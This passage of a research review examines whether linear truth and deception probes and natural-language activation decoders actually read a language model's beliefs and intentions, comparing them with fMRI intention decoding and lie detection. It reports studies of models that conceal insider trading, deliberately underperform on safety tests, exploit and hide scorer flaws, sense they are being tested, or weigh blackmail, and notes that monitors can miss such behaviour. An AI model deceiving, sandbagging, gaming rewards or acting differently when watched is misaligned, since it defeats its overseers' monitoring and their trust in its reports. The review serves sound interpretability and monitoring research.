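Sadeghi and Becker come close to this test. They labelled 4,000 questions separately for each model, according to whether at least one of its six answers was correct. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. The models' labels agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the example with 1,000 questions, kappa is 0.6. The result is encouraging, but a probe that detects obscure subjects could score well on all three models, because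 questions about those subjects are hard for every model. The carried probe's accuracy on only the questions that the two models' labels differ on would be more informative.

One of Bakker and Louizos's failures may be better evidence of shared content than many of their successes. Their probes for the correct option had a poor average on TruthfulQA, mainly because every probe carried to Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on those questions, performed close to chance. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well, and carried probes for the option a model would choose worked almost perfectly across the group. Plausibly, the probes for the correct option had learned to detect the chosen option, which is usually correct in an accurate model but often wrong in Llama-3.2-3B. If so, they were detecting something about the model's own answer and not just the text, which was the same for every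 model.

Researchers could also create a disagreement in belief between two models. Fine-tuning by Nutter and colleagues made models treat an invented company as real. Researchers could carry a truth probe from an unrelated, unmodified model to one of these fine-tuned models, fitting the map only on texts unrelated to the company. They would then give both models the sentence "This company exists". A probe that depends on the text should give the same reading for both, while a probe that reads belief should score the sentence as false in the unmodified model and true in the fine-tuned one.

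## Do truth and deception probes read belief and intention?

A truth probe that passed the test with the invented company would still not detect deception, because deceiving someone requires an intention as well as a belief. Neuroscientists have tried to decode intentions from human brains, and they have the advantage that people can show afterwards what they intended.

### Decoding a hidden choice

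In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) asked eight people to choose secretly between adding and subtracting two numbers. The numbers appeared after a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, during which nothing on the screen depended on the choice. Two seconds after the numbers, a screen showed four possible answers: the sum, the difference and two wrong numbers. The button a person pressed revealed which task they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

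For each small sphere of voxels, the team trained a linear classifier on seven of a person's scanning runs and tested it on the eighth. Using activity during the delay, classifiers in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, predicted the choice with an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The overall level of activity there was the same for both choices, so the information was in the pattern. The 71% is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best of the many places the team searched. Each classifier was also trained and tested on the same person, so the result doesn't show that the same intention produces similar patterns in different people.

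The signal might be a memory of the previous choice, which could let a decoder beat chance. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, point out that people who try to choose at random switch too often. When two of these researchers repeated the adding-or-subtracting task without a scanner, a classifier given only a person's previous choice correctly predicted the next one 61.6% of the time.

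Memory alone is unlikely to explain the 71% accuracy. If the original participants were about as predictable, even perfectly decoding their previous choice would predict the next one only 61.6% of the time. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) tested the memory explanation on two later experiments, in which brain activity predicted choices several seconds before people believed they were making them. If that activity were left over from the previous choice, it should predict that choice better than the upcoming one, but the team could not decode the previous choice from it at all.

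A decoded intention may also depend on the situation. Uithol, Görgen and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, asked people to imagine themselves at breakfast or in a supermarket and decide whether to open something or put it down. A short description made one action sensible. In the 26 people whose scans they analysed, classifiers identified the intended action 54% to 56% of the time within one setting, slightly but reliably better than chance. They also worked when the reason for the action changed. Classifiers trained in one setting and tested in the other were 49.8% to 51.9% accurate, no better than chance. The signal was weak even within one setting, so the test could have missed a small component that the two settings share.

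Researchers cannot simply repeat the adding-or-subtracting experiment on a language model. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so two runs on the same prompt are identical until sampling produces a different word. If a hidden choice differs between two runs, the text must differ too, either in the prompt or in what the model has written since. A probe could therefore always be detecting the difference in text instead of the intention.

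### Lie detection with brain scans

fMRI lie-detection studies often claim accuracies of 90% or more, according to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, and companies such as Cephos and No Lie MRI have marketed the method. But the participants in these studies were willing and reasonably relaxed, unlike most suspects.

A usable lie detector would also have to work on people whose scans were not used to train it. Researchers can ask a participant to tell dozens of practice lies, but an investigator can't expect a guilty suspect to supply labelled examples. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* lists the variable reliability of comparisons between groups and individuals among the practical limits of fMRI.

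A bigger problem is that participants may be lying on request, which deceives nobody. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, for example, the experimenters told participants to lie on half of 120 questions about themselves and general knowledge, and to tell the truth on the rest. The instruction stayed on the screen throughout each trial. A classifier trained on such scans could learn to detect the instruction, or the effort of following it.

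Many methods also rely on the assumption that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it, as *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains. The scan would then show conflict between two answers. Practised liars may feel little conflict, and honest people may feel a lot if they are frightened. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* supports this concern. The study measured blood oxygen in 32 people by shining light through the scalp, and found that activity in regions linked to inhibition identified infrequent liars but not frequent ones.

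Outside the laboratory, people may try to beat an fMRI lie detection test. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, a 2013 review, notes that a trained person can do mental arithmetic during the control questions, which shrinks the contrast between truth and lies. At the time, researchers did not know whether rehearsed lies were harder to detect. The review adds that a questioner who expects guilt may influence the suspect's brain activity.

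### The first truth and deception probes

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction, and that a probe trained on one set of statements often works on another. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes for deception on Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the training data as pairs of short conversations. A system prompt (the standing instruction at the start) told the model to be honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. Both replies began with the same true fact. The probe was trained on each reply up to a point where it could still end truthfully or falsely. Goldowsky-Dill's team tested the probes on transcripts in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

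The probe uses only activations from the reply, but these also carry information from the system prompt. It can therefore detect the instruction to deceive even when the reply is an innocent sentence about Pluto, much as a classifier could from a subject's brain scans.

### Truth probes on seven kinds of falsehood

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built seven datasets to test how well probes trained on one kind of falsehood detect another.

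| Kind | Counts as honest | Counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling it "not wrong" |
| Sycophantic | The model keeps its answer, which the user shares | The model switches to the user's different answer |
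| Expectation-inverted | A false statement, after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest | A true statement, after the same instruction |

For the first five kinds, the researchers supplied the replies, so the model processed falsehoods it had not chosen, but it generated the sycophantic lies itself. The researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics without any hints. They then repeated the questions after a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched from its first answer to the expert's, they counted the new answer as a lie.

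On Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood it was trained on. Probes for the first five kinds also worked well on one another's falsehoods, and the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes based on earlier work, including Goldowsky-Dill's, also failed on those lies.

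The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies did worse than guessing on the first five kinds, with an AUC of about 0.28. Every "lie" in its training data was a true statement, so the probe partly learned to score true statements as lies. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of about 0.72.

The opposite test is harder to explain. A probe trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55 on expectation-inverted lies. It should have scored close to 0 if it detected falsehood in any context, because all of these lies are true, and close to 1 if it detected departures from what the user had asked for. The instruction to pretend to be dishonest may have changed how the model represented the statements that followed.

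These true statements may also not be lies, since the model presumably believes them. A belief probe that classified them as honest would be correct, but its output would count as an error under the dataset's labels.

### Why probes miss sycophantic lies

Some of the sycophantic answers may not be lies either. A model might change its mind because an expert disagrees, as a student might with a professor. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, more often when its first answer was wrong or less confident. Honest persuasion would produce the same pattern. Ying and colleagues got similar results using only questions the model had first answered correctly, but an expert can also persuade a model that a correct answer is wrong.

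A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected them well, so the activations distinguish them from the honest answers. But the expert agreed with the model's first answer in the honest examples and disagreed with it in the lies. The probe could have succeeded just by detecting a conflict between the model's first answer and the expert's, much as brain scans may detect conflict in a liar.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were made from. Probes trained on plain statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 on the base versions of both a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the chat versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Chat training apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, and the researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models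 are more sycophantic.

There is little evidence for that explanation. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Chat training may also make a model more likely to accept an expert's claim as true, in which case fewer of its switches would be lies. A truth probe that detects some sycophantic answers on a base model may detect fewer on the chat model, even after it is refitted.

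### Why one probe can cover every kind

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them, about as well as the best specialised probes. A single direction therefore worked for all the kinds, but training the specialised probes had not found it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Compared with honest statements, factual lies average 2 higher on the first number and the same on the second, while sycophantic lies average the same on the first and 2 higher on the second. A probe trained on factual lies has weights (1, 0), so it separates factual lies from honest statements by 2 and sycophantic lies by 0. A probe trained on both kinds has weights (1, 1) and separates each by 2, but its score includes the noise in both numbers. If each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5,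 the extra noise lowers the AUC only slightly, from 0.998 for a specialised probe to 0.977 for the joint one.

The model in this example has no common representation of lying, and the joint probe adds two unrelated signals. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, more than enough for a probe to add separate signals for seven kinds of falsehood in the same way. The joint probe's success therefore shows that one classifier can cover every kind in its training data, but it is weak evidence that the model has a general representation of dishonesty.

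Ying and colleagues propose that some directions are shared by every kind of falsehood, some by a few kinds, and some are specific to one. To test this, they found directions that worked for all kinds and removed them from the activations. New probes trained on what remained still detected the kind of falsehood they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others. This is good evidence for the narrow directions. The broad ones are harder to interpret, and the researchers suggest that they may be combinations of narrow ones.

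The study also found a way to measure whether two probes will agree. The ordinary cosine between their directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A better measure weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations, the measure for probes w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, and it explained 98% of the variation. But a developer can't use it as a warning about an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind. Ying and colleagues caution that new forms of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector.

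### How much the wording gives away

Truth probes need a text-only baseline too. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calls the baseline's score the "floor". For true and false statements, the baseline counts single words, word pairs and short runs of letters, and learns only from the probe's training examples.

A transfer test has to measure the floor under the same change of data as the probe. Garg trains several types of classifier on the statements used to train the probe, picks the best one using held-out statements from the same source, and applies it unchanged to the new dataset. If the floor is close to chance and the probe's score is not, wording learned from the training data cannot explain the probe's success.

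Garg applied this test to Marks and Tegmark's probes on two sizes of Llama 2. The figures are accuracies, so random guessing would score 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
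| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two results are impressive because the probes were almost always right, even though the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. In the first row, the probe scored 0.48 above the floor out of a possible 0.51, or 94%. These probes had detected something that true statements on very different subjects share.

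The last two rows show how a probe can go wrong after narrow training. "Ninety is larger than sixty" is true and "ninety is smaller than sixty" is false. A classifier that learned to associate large opening numbers with truth will therefore swap true and false in the second dataset, as the wording-only classifier did every time. The 13B model's probe was nearly as bad, so it may have learned a similar rule. Training on statements together with their opposites keeps a probe from learning such rules, because the same words then appear equally often in true and false statements.

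A probe's high accuracy within one dataset can be very weak evidence that it reads belief. On the number comparisons, predictions from wording alone were right 97% to 99% of the time when Garg trained and tested on the same dataset. The same problem affects a 2024 report that probes could read users' traits from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The probes identified age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but predictions from wording alone reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations to display these traits, so the data cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat forms beliefs about its users.

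A low score from a word-counting classifier rules out only the shortcuts that such a classifier can learn. Recognising a correct Spanish translation takes knowledge, and the model has that knowledge whether or not the probe reads its beliefs. Testing whether a probe reads belief requires statements that the model is wrong about, and there are few of those among simple statements about cities and translations.

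### Using characters as coordinates

A narrow probe may fail on new data because a full activation contains too many accidental features that the probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to exclude those features. They proposed that a model produces text by playing a character, so the differences between honest and dishonest characters might capture deception better than labelled examples do.

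They asked Llama-3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Each character answered the same ten questions, and they averaged the model's activations for each character into one vector. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the model's default assistant fell near the honest group.

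To build a probe, the researchers reduced each activation to its positions along the first three directions and trained a logistic regression on those three numbers. They did the same for sycophancy, using flatterers and blunt critics, and tested the probes on five datasets for each behaviour. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on full activations. Transfer improved most where the full-activation probes had been weakest. Some probes lost accuracy on new examples from their own training dataset, presumably because the features removed by the reduction had helped there.

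The improvement is promising but hard to quantify because some of the test sets are tiny. The smallest has 22 examples, so reclassifying one or two could noticeably change the score. Probes also transferred poorly between two groups of sycophancy datasets, though the new coordinates helped.

The deceptive characters in this experiment mostly mislead by leaving things out. A spin doctor, for example, can list only favourable facts, all of them true. The resulting direction therefore can't depend only on falsehood, which makes it more relevant to deception than a truth probe. But the researchers built it from characters the model was told to play, so it may detect the role rather than any intention to mislead.

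### Four things a deception probe may detect

A high score from a deception probe could mean that the statement is false, that the model believes it is false, that the model intends to mislead someone, or that it is playing a deceptive role. In most datasets, several of these change together.

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes for Llama-3.1-8B on paired conversations like Goldowsky-Dill's, then tested them on two other datasets. The results depended heavily on the dataset. In AI Liar, the assistant's answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the background in the system prompt changes. Four of the five probes had AUCs above 0.95. In Roleplaying, the prompt gives a character a reason to lie in both versions, and only the answer changes. The best probe there had an AUC of 0.706.

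A probe that detected only a deceptive role could do well on AI Liar, but it would score 0.5 on Roleplaying because the role never changes there. The probes on the 8B model seem to rely on the role more than their AI Liar scores suggest. Goldowsky-Dill's probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, so it must have detected more than the role. Bajwa and Poesio think model size explains the difference, though they did not test a larger model.

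Each pair of explanations calls for its own test.

| To tell apart | Test case | Has it been run? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood and believed falsehood | The model sincerely gives a wrong answer | Partly: Ying and colleagues labelled sycophantic lies by the model's first answer, which was sometimes wrong |
| Falsehood and intention | The model misleads someone with true statements | Partly: Mahadik and Skapars used characters who mislead by omission |
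| Falsehood and role | A dishonest character sometimes tells the truth | Yes, in Roleplaying and the expectation-inverted data |
| Believed falsehood and intention | A teacher asks the model for wrong answers to use in a quiz | Partly: the first five datasets of Ying and colleagues contain falsehoods the model did not choose |
| Believed falsehood and role | A dishonest character says something the model believes | Yes, in the expectation-inverted data, if the model knows the facts |
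| Intention and role | The model bluffs in a game, or hides something without being told to | Partly: Goldowsky-Dill's team trained on instructed deception and tested on concealed insider trading |

Sincere mistakes are the easiest of these cases to collect, because every model makes them. Researchers could ask questions in a neutral setting, keep the wrong answers that the model repeats confidently when the questions are rephrased, and run a truth probe on them. The probe should flag these answers if it tracks falsehood, but not if it tracks the model's beliefs. The carried probes of Bakker and Louizos seemed to follow the option a model had chosen, which hints that the answers would not be flagged.

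The models that Berger studied could supply statements that are true but misleading. A probe for intention should catch these statements, which a truth probe misses. The researcher also needs honest texts for comparison that leave out just as much, for example because the user asked for a short answer. Otherwise, a probe could succeed just by detecting that something is missing.

Separating intention from role is hardest, because researchers usually produce deception by instructing the model to deceive. The insider-trading test is valuable because, according to Mahadik and Skapars, models in such scenarios conceal misconduct under pressure without a direct instruction to deceive. But a probe might respond to the wrongdoing rather than to the intention to deceive. Cooney's results with hidden beliefs are less encouraging, and Nyoma tested *Rift*'s cross-family probes only on instructed lies.

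The quiz would be easy to add to any of these tests. When a teacher asks for three wrong answers about the French Revolution, the model writes statements it believes are false, and the teacher knows they are false. A probe that flags these statements may be correctly detecting falsehoods, but not an intention to mislead.

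## When a decoder answers in words, how much comes from the activation?

A probe returns only a score, so researchers need further tests to work out whether it detects a falsehood, a role or an intention. A decoder that answers in sentences can give a more specific output, such as "the model is writing wrong answers for a quiz". But it contains a generative model, a network trained to produce fluent text or realistic pictures, which can fill gaps in a weak signal with plausible details that did not come from the activation.

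### Pictures from shuffled brain data

Recent methods for reconstructing what a person sees work in two steps. A linear model turns brain activity into numbers that describe the picture the person saw, and an image generator turns those numbers into a realistic picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested two such methods, which had given impressive results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection.

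In one of the original studies, researchers generated five pictures for each one a person saw and showed the closest match. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after independently shuffling each voxel's values among the test pictures, so the data no longer contained information about what the person had seen. They still obtained convincing reconstructions.

The choice of pictures helps explain this. They fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the groups overlap heavily between training and testing. If y₁ to y_N are the descriptions of the training pictures, a linear decoder's prediction is always a weighted sum of them,

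ŷ = m₁y₁ + … + m_N y_N,

where the brain activity sets the weights. With so few groups, predictions stay close to descriptions from the training set. The generator then draws a realistic giraffe, and picking the best of five makes a good match more likely.

Two tests by Shirakawa and colleagues support this explanation. In the first, they compared the predicted description with the correct test picture and the 8,859 training pictures. For the features that guide the image generator, at least one training picture was almost always closer to the prediction than the correct picture was. In the second, they removed a group of pictures, such as skiing, from the training data. The decoder then often failed to place a single picture from that group correctly, though it did much better with an equally large training set that included the group. They conclude that these reconstructions are mostly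 a blend of classification and hallucination, in which the decoder selects a familiar category and the generator fills in the rest.

A common test misses the problem. It asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the right picture than to one other picture from the test set. Suppose the test set has k equal groups, and the decoder guesses within a group but is right with probability q when the two pictures come from different groups. Its accuracy is then

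0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

With 40 groups and q = 1, a decoder that recognises only the group scores 98.75%.

Realistic pictures are no better as evidence, because the generator makes genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out. A harder identification task separates them. If genuine reconstructions can be matched to the right image among 100 about 90% of the time, and spurious ones 1% of the time, a correct match is 90 times as likely with a genuine reconstruction as with a spurious one. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, also calls for a control with no usable signal, to measure how much the generator produces on its own.

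An older, simpler method tested by Shirakawa and colleagues did not have this problem. It gave faithful reconstructions on both the Natural Scene Dataset and a second dataset that keeps training and test categories apart. On the second dataset, the two newer methods produced realistic but wrong pictures, even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes.

### A text decoder with better controls

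*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) produced sentences from brain activity with a method designed to limit what the language model could add. Six people watched short videos during fMRI. Horikawa trained linear decoders for each person to predict, from brain activity, the features that a language model computes from written captions of the videos. For a new video, the method searches for a sentence whose features match the decoded ones. It starts from a placeholder for an unknown word, then repeats two steps 100 times: it uses a second language model to generate candidates with new words, and it keeps the candidates that match best.

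The resulting sentences identified the right video among 100 about half the time. When people recalled the videos, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best participants, although the decoders had been trained only on brain activity from viewing.

The second language model could have imposed grammar and a sensible story on a jumble of decoded words. To test this, Horikawa trained new decoders on captions with their words in random order. With these decoders, the search produced incoherent strings that still contained suitable words. The same language model suggested words in both cases, so it was not enough on its own to create the structure. Shuffling the words of finished descriptions also made them worse for identifying videos, although they still did fairly well. The search could also recover many original captions from their true features, so the step from features to text lost little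 information. The two picture methods failed the equivalent test because their generators did not reproduce a picture even from its true description.

These controls do not rule out another possible source of structure, the training captions. A decoder trained on ordinary videos may learn that dogs usually bite men, and then produce that sentence even when the man bit the dog. Horikawa did not test such unusual scenes, and describes the output as a translation shaped by prior knowledge rather than "a pure readout or reconstruction of brain states".

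### How a verbalizer learns to describe activations

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar tool for language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) pairs two networks, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer describes one activation in words, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. Training has four steps.

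1. Give both networks a starting point. The researchers record activations at the ends of text snippets and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

2. Insert a new activation, h, into the verbalizer where a word's vector would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.

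3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which computes an estimate, ĥ.

4. Adjust both networks. The reconstructor learns by regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖². A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the first step.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

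where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first step usually brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 0) when it reads about a forest and (−1, 0) when it reads about a market. If the verbalizer writes "market" for the first and "forest" for the second, the reconstructor can learn to turn "market" into (1, 0) and "forest" into (−1, 0). The FVE is then 1, although both descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions don't even have to be readable. In some early runs without the first step, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

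### The evidence from Anthropic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the descriptions are informative anyway. On five tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation, descriptions from three Claude models generally improved as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one test for Claude Opus 4.6. They note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that reading activations adds anything.

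The case studies are stronger evidence because the team could check them in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

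In another test, an AI agent had to investigate a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. With the verbalizer, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained some information from the documents that taught the model about the flaws. The test therefore can't show how much came from the activation, though an investigator may not care whether a clue comes from there or from the verbalizer's weights.

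The most ambitious application is to look for models that suspect they are being tested but don't write this down. The team decoded 50 activations from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and on seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned a test. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. When the researchers made the evaluation prompts more realistic, the rate on evaluations fell or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the same pattern would appear if the activation encoded artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The change in the rate shows that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

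Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that descriptions often contain false details, and that the rate of false claims stays roughly constant during training. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Readers can check such claims against the text, but not claims about the model's thinking. They add that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain, and that researchers can't tell which part of the activation led to which words.

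### Changing one claim at a time

In July 2026, Dingeto tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims, using a publicly released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims, a language model replaced the claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the description unchanged. If the reconstructor relied on the claim, the rebuilt activation should have moved away from the original.

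The unedited descriptions scored 0.84 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. 1.6% lowered it by more than 0.10, and 4.2% by more than 0.02.

These figures are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The edits also need to change only the target claim. One language model that Dingeto tried often rewrote more than that, which made the share of claims that seemed to matter about seven times too high.

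The words as a whole did matter, since paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only to 0.75, while hiding their content words lowered it to 0.04. Many words together convey that a text is about a legal dispute, for example, so changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes little difference. Most of the specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation, at least in a form that simple probes can read. Linear probes recovered about 6% of the specifics and 18% of the gist from a single activation, after correction for guessing. The verbalizer appears to make up the missing details, much as the image generator does with a giraffe.

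*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar gap with another test of a Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer. The reconstructor turned several descriptions into activations, and the test checked which came closest to the real one. The verbalizer's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions with a single claim changed only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so that result is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

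The 60.2% may be too low, because the test assumes that the verbalizer's description is true. If the original claim was false, there was no right answer to prefer. On the other hand, the test used the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer and compared its output with the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

### Starting from falsehoods

The guesses used in the first step of training might matter more than the activations. In 2026, other researchers tested this by training verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B with altered guesses.

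In one version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

In another version, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. The verbalizer trained on these statements reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on ordinary guesses. A language model judged 99.3% of the first verbalizer's output implausible. Reinforcement learning had removed words that didn't help reconstruction but left most of the false ones.

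The ordinary verbalizer was not very accurate either. The share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, even as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. In a side experiment, a verbalizer trained only on the part of each guess that described the last word reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood stood for.

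Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and larger ones can do better. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 verbalizer, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the verbalizer trained on falsehoods, so a developer can't use FVE to choose the more truthful of two verbalizers.

### A second reader

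If a verbalizer and its reconstructor always train together, they can develop a private code in which, for example, "market" means forest. Dingeto looked for such codes using artificial stories in which a template set every fact. The activations came from small models reading these stories, at a point after the name, place and object but before the character's activity and the ending. One description scored 0.94 even though most of it was wrong.

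| Detail | In the story | In the description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | Forest | Market | 0.10 |
| Object | Compass | Mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | Juggle | Paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | Bead | Shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. The model had not yet reached the part of the story with the activity, so the activation could not have contained it, and the word "paint" must have conveyed something else. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training.

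Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of coded words that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% with the original reconstructor to between 8% and 23% with the new one. True words still affected the new one's reconstruction, so it was not simply worse at the task.

Testing a description with a second reconstructor resembles trying a brain decoder on a second person. If the description works with only one reconstructor, its words may follow a convention shared only by that reconstructor and the network that wrote the description.

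An alignment map can repair a brain decoder that fails on a second person. A reader should not need such a map for a description in English, because the words already have public meanings. If a second network has to learn that "market" means forest, the description will mislead anyone who reads it.

The second reconstructor must also be independent of the first, because two reconstructors trained on the same guesses by Claude could learn the same misleading patterns. Dingeto partly addressed this by training another reconstructor on descriptions with different phrasing and word order, and got nearly the same result.

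Several researchers have instead changed the wording of the descriptions while keeping the same reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. When Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite the descriptions, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was replaced with one of another activation.

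These results make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they don't rule out the kind found in the stories. A paraphrase that changes "market" to "bazaar" keeps the same false meaning, so the original reconstructor may still treat it as meaning forest, but a second reader would not.

### What can a reader trust?

Anthropic's researchers advise reading descriptions for themes rather than individual claims. They give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are true more often. The later tests mostly support this advice. The descriptions that Denamganaï tested always identified the right conversation, and Dingeto's paraphrases kept most of their score.

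A decoder can also recover a specific detail from an activation if that detail stands out. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which named the secret word for most of the models. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, which may leave the word as the main content.

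Verbalizers are therefore useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can check in other ways, as with the Russian answers. They can also help compare groups of transcripts, for example to see whether mentions of testing become rarer as prompts become more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that such rates are relative, so finding mentions of testing in 20% of transcripts doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

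A single sentence from a decoder is poor evidence of what a model believes, and so is the absence of one. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, remarks about being tested appeared more often in the model's own text than in the decoder's descriptions. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to these remarks didn't mention testing, so a developer who relied on them would have missed something the model had written openly.

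Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to read for themes and then verify works least well where safety researchers most need it. Researchers can check a hypothesis about training data by searching the data, but a hidden goal in a deployed model may leave nothing similar to search. Reading for themes may not help detect deception either. "The model knows this answer is wrong" and "the model is unsure of this answer" have the same theme but differ in one claim, and that kind of difference barely affects reconstruction.

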